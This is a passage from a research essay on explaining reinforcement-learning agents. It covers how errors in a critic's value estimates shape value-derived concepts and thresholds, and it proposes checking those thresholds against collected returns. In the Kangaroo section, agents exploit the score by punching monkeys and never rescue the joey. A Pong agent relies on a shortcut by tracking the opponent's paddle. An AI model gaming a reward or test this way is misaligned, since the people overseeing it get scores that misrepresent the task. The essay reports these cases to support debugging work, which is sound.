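Actor-critic agents have a different problem. The critic's training targets are partly built from its own earlier estimates, so it can match them well and still be wrong about the return. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) tested the critics of agents trained with PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO. On a simulated walking robot, the critics matched their targets closely, even on new data, but were off by about 50 percent from the true value. The critics still helped, since agents trained without one earned almost ten times less reward.

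Some of the error comes from training the critic too little. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) argue in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* that the true value often rises faster than the critic can follow as the agent improves. They found that giving the critic more updates in each round of training was enough for a basic policy-gradient algorithm to match or beat PPO on standard control tasks. The default number of critic updates varies widely across common software libraries, and the defaults they list for TRPO range from 5 to 80 per round.

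Even a large error in the critic's value estimates may leave the thresholds unchanged. If every estimate were exactly half the true value, all variances would shrink by the same factor and the best thresholds would stay the same. The thresholds move when the critic's errors change the relative differences in value between states.

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found such an error in language models trained to solve mathematics problems. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and a state is the text written so far. To estimate a state's true value, they let the model continue from it many times and counted how often it succeeded. The success rate often changed sharply between neighbouring states while the critic's estimate hardly moved, and sometimes the estimate moved in the wrong direction. They call this "value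 flattening".

The same result appeared in FrozenLake, a grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. On larger grids with the same training settings, the critic's estimates were smoother and less accurate.

Part of their explanation is a property of the training loss. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every state in an answer has the same target, R. For T states with estimates v₁ to v_T and mean v̄, the loss splits into two parts:

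(1/T) · Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) · Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the critic's estimates within the answer, so training pushes those estimates closer together. Suppose the estimates are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 and the answer turns out to be correct. The loss is 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.26. Replacing all four estimates with their mean, 0.6, lowers it to 0.16.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the loss over many answers is still lowest when each estimate equals the true success rate, so a flexible critic with enough data should learn the differences. Li and colleagues also point out that neighbouring states look almost the same to the critic, so it receives many nearly identical updates. Training the critic on only three well-separated states per answer reduced its error by 11 to 36 percent, depending on how far into the answer they measured it.

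Two other studies of language models found similar problems with critics. *Hista and Numca* (2026) reports that PPO critics' estimates collapse towards the average reward for a group of answers. In *Privy to the Foil* (2026), an ordinary PPO critic ranked pairs of states correctly about 78 percent of the time at the last position tested, compared with 94 percent for an improved critic.

Flattening can move a threshold as well as hide it. Suppose the true value jumps from 0 to 10 at x = 0.3, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the critic instead learns a steady rise between x = 0 and x = 0.6, the best cut moves from 0.3 to 0.37. Flattening may affect the lander's critic less than a language model's, because the lander receives rewards throughout its flight and has only eight state features.

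### States the agent rarely visits

A critic has little to learn from in states the agent rarely reaches. *ADDQ* (2025) proves for a simple task that Q-learning's average overestimate after n episodes is at least on the order of

σ · √(k log k) / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and k is the number of actions. Halving this minimum takes four times as many episodes. Large errors can therefore persist in the corners of the state space that a skilled agent avoids, such as very fast descents.

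Variance reduction gives little weight to a small group of states, but a large enough error in the critic's values for them can offset their small number. If the critic is 40 points too high in one percent of the states and correct elsewhere, a cut that separates those states scores about as well as one that marks a real difference of 8 points between two equal halves of the data.

### When the reward leaves something out

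Even a perfect critic estimates only the reward it was trained on. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the way earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch, scoring fairly well without completing the level. When the researchers added a reward based on the distance to the joey, their agent completed the level.

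Concepts defined by dividing the original agent's value function into ranges would describe how useful a position is for punching monkeys. A position near the monkeys could count as "good" by the critic's estimate, the agent's actual score and the best possible score. Comparing these three value functions cannot reveal the problem, because they all use the same reward.

### Faithful but mistaken

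One reply is that an explanation should be faithful to the agent even where the agent is wrong. In the landing example, moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 would make the label "safe" correct but hide the critic's mistake. If an engineer sees the craft crash from a speed of 0.6 and learns that the critic predicted a safe landing there, the engineer knows which states to add to the training data.

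This is a good argument for using the explanation in debugging, provided the label makes clear that it describes the critic's estimate. If the label says "speeds below 0.7 are safe" instead of the accurate "the critic expects a high return below 0.7", an operator who relies on it could lose the craft. The engineer also needs the crash records, because the threshold alone doesn't reveal the critic's mistake.

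An explanation can also match the critic without matching how the agent makes decisions. A greedy Q-learning agent chooses actions using the critic's estimates, but an actor-critic agent uses its critic only during training, so deleting the critic afterwards would not change the agent's behavior. The critic's errors may have shaped the policy during training, but a threshold taken from the critic does not describe anything the actor-critic agent computes when it acts.

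The same distinction complicates one of Jiang and colleagues' arguments. They note that their thresholds agree well with human intuition, which is encouraging if we want sensible concepts. But this agreement does not show whether the explanation is faithful, because faithful thresholds should look odd if the critic is mistaken.

### Lopsided landers

Bewley and Lawry give an example of an agent's real weakness showing up in its value. The lander they studied was the highest-performing agent in a public collection. The task is symmetric, yet the agent earned more when it approached from the left. Their method, TripleTree, calculates value from collected returns, so this difference can't come from a critic's error.

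Simulated paths from their model suggested why. The agent approached more widely from the right and sometimes missed the landing zone, then had to shuffle along the ground into position. It also returned smoothly to upright when tilted to one side but tended to overshoot when tilted to the other. Bewley and Lawry call the policy "chronically asymmetric" despite its high reward.

For this agent, the concept "approaching from the left" would help predict the return. That wouldn't mean landing from the left is easier, because the best policy should do equally well from both sides.

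Jiang and colleagues' published thresholds for horizontal position and angle are lopsided too. This could be due to an error in the critic, chance, or the agent's habits.

We can use the symmetry of the task to tell these apart. We mirror a recorded state by reversing the signs of the horizontal position, horizontal speed, angle and turning speed, and swapping the two leg contacts. An ideal agent would have the same expected return from both states. If the critic's estimates for the two differ, we run the agent many times from each. The agent is better on one side if the returns differ in the same way, and the critic is wrong if they don't differ. If the critic gives equal estimates to nearly all mirrored pairs, the lopsided thresholds come from the visited states or from chance.

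### The agent that watched the wrong paddle

Delfosse and colleagues found a more surprising mistake in a Pong agent. Their concept-based agents describe the game through objects and relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and choose actions with a decision tree. One agent's tree based its moves on the distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

In Pong, an agent can track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball with a small delay, which keeps the correlation between their heights above 0.99. To test whether the agents depended on this shortcut, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Their own agents and ordinary deep networks both fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, had not revealed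 this dependence in the deep networks. They marked the ball and both paddles as relevant, which looks sensible for Pong.

The concept-based agent was easy to repair. The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, and it learned to play both versions of the game.

Value-based cuts would probably have missed this shortcut. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99, so they would yield nearly the same thresholds whichever one the agent used. An explanation could then cite the ball when the agent was using the paddle. The critic could still predict the return correctly as long as the opponent stayed visible. The tree exposed the shortcut because it showed which feature led to the action, and hiding the paddle confirmed that the agent depended on it.

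### Explaining behaviour, outcomes and predictions separately

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish between explaining an agent's behaviour (the action it chooses), its outcomes (the returns it gets) and its predictions (estimates of those returns). For each, they use Shapley values to divide the credit among the state features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the result when we reveal that feature, taken over every order in which we could reveal the features.

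Their tic-tac-toe example shows how far the answers can differ. Two perfect players always draw, so every state is worth 0. In one position, the agent must block its opponent's line or lose. The explanation of the outcome gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block. The explanation of the prediction gives every square zero credit, because a draw is certain whatever the board looks like. For the same reason, variance reduction would find no cut on this agent's values.

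The credit can even have opposite signs. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent has to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct. This clue helps the agent choose its next guess, so the clue gets positive credit for both behaviour and outcome. But the clue leaves two possible codes, while a clue of zero would have left only one. It therefore lowers the predicted return and gets negative credit for that prediction.

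Explanations of thresholds derived from a value function are explanations of predictions. Beechey and colleagues deliberately don't consider whether a prediction is accurate, so their framework would explain a mistaken critic as readily as a correct one. They warn that earlier researchers who applied Shapley values to a value function risked misunderstanding the agent if they read the results as explanations of behaviour. Interpretation is difficult even with the right target, and Beechey and colleagues report that they accidentally swapped the contributions of two coordinates in a taxi task in their own earlier paper. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a follow-up, makes the framework practical for larger problems.

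### Can readers spot a flawed agent?

Inherited mistakes are useful for debugging only if people can notice them. Researchers have tested this in several ways. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), 13 graduate students examined a simulated driving agent that drove normally until a certain event changed its behaviour. They had to identify the event, first by choosing from four options, and describe what changed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) used a larger randomised trial to measure whether explanations of an agent's failures helped people recognise the causes and whether they increased trust. In the trial, 37 people received explanations and 33 did not.

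Trust and understanding need to be measured separately, because an explanation can raise trust in an agent that does not deserve it. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses another risk, that the explanation itself is false. Its 29 participants predicted an agent's next move, first without explanations and then with them. Some explanations contained invented details, and participants also reported whether they had noticed any.

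To test whether value-derived concepts pass on the critic's mistakes, we could choose a case where the critic expects a high return at speeds up to 0.7, but the agent fails to land from 0.6. We could tell one group that "safe" ends at 0.7 and another that the critic expects a high return up to 0.7, then ask both whether the agent will land from 0.6. If the first group were more confident in the wrong answer, the wording would be at fault as well as the critic. A third group could also see the agent's landing record, which would show whether people can find the mistake when they have the evidence.

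### What an error of δ can cost

For concept selection, Raman and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from wrong action values. Suppose every estimate is within δ of the true action value. The concepts chosen with the estimates then have an abstraction error at most 4δ above the lowest possible with the same number of concepts. The proof has three steps:

1. The difference between two action values can be wrong by at most 2δ, because each of them can be wrong by δ. The same limit applies to the Q-distance between two states.
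2. An abstraction error is the largest of several Q-distances, so its estimate is also wrong by at most 2δ.
3. The best set can look worse than it is by 2δ, and another set can look better than it is by 2δ. The algorithm can therefore pick a set that is worse by up to 4δ.

For example, suppose δ is 1 and the best set has an abstraction error of 3. That set might appear to have an error of 5, and so might a set whose true error is 7. The algorithm could then choose the worse set.

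Inserting the extra 4δ into the bound by Abel and colleagues gives a limit on the lost return, but not a useful one. With γ = 0.99, that bound is informative only for abstraction errors below 0.005, so δ would have to be below 0.00125.

The theorem requires a limit on the error for every action in every state, including states the agent has hardly ever visited. Its proof also assumes that the algorithm finds the set with the smallest estimated abstraction error, which the version used in the experiments does not guarantee. Finally, the theorem takes the reward as given, so it does not cover cases like Kangaroo.

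We can derive a similar limit for variance reduction. If the critic's typical (root mean square) error is δ, the best single cut on its estimates leaves a typical spread in the true values within the intervals at most 2δ larger than the best cut on the true values would. The threshold can still move far, even when δ is small. In the earlier tilt example, cuts at -0.62 and 0.62 were equally good, so a tiny error in the critic could move the first cut from one to the other.

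Raman and colleagues also tested their method with imperfect agents. In MiniGrid, they stopped training the original agent at various points, each time selecting concepts using its action values and training a new agent on those concepts. The new agents performed optimally even when the original had trained for only 100,000 steps. The two simpler selection methods did at least 18 percent worse at every stage.

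This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a new agent, although it comes from a single task. The half-trained agent only has to show which distinctions matter, and the new agent can then use them to learn better actions. An explanation of the half-trained agent still includes its mistakes, because the agent's wrong values are part of what we are trying to describe.

### Checking the critic against returns

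We can look for inherited errors by deriving the thresholds twice, once from the critic's estimates and once from the returns the agent collects. Both searches should use the same recorded states and the same number of intervals. The returns should be calculated with the same discount factor used to train the critic, and the agent should act as it would in use, without random exploration. Flights should run to their natural end so that a time limit does not distort the returns.

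One return per state is enough to place the cuts. A single return depends on luck, but variance reduction compares the averages of large groups, where luck largely cancels out if there are many flights. As before, resampling whole flights shows how much each threshold varies.

To check individual states, we have to run the agent from each one repeatedly. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) used this approach to measure the error of its critics, with 2,048 runs for each of 256 state-action pairs, or about 524,000 in total. For the lander, checking only the states between two conflicting thresholds would take fewer runs.

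In the table below, a "clear" cut is one that barely moves under resampling and removes a substantial share of the variance.

| Cut on the critic's estimates | Cut on the returns | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| clear | clear, in the same place | The critic is right about where this agent's return changes. |
| clear | clear, in a different place | The critic misplaces the change. The states between the cuts need inspection. |
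| clear | none | The critic expects a difference that the agent doesn't experience, or there are too few flights to detect it. |
| none | clear | The critic has flattened or missed a real change. |
| none | none | This feature has no threshold worth naming on its own. |

In the landing example, the critic would give a threshold of 0.7 and the returns would give 0.5. Starting the craft at 0.6 a few times would show which threshold matches its actual landings. Even if the thresholds agree, comparing the critic's average value on each side with the average return is still useful, because a critic that halves every value gives the right thresholds but predicts the wrong returns.

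Agreement does not show that the agent plays well or for the right reasons. The Pong agent could pass this check in every ordinary game, and the Kangaroo agent could pass it while ignoring the joey. To detect these problems, we would have to hide the opponent's paddle in Pong and derive the thresholds from the returns again. In Kangaroo, we would have to replace the game's score with a record of whether the agent reached the joey, and see whether the thresholds stay the same.
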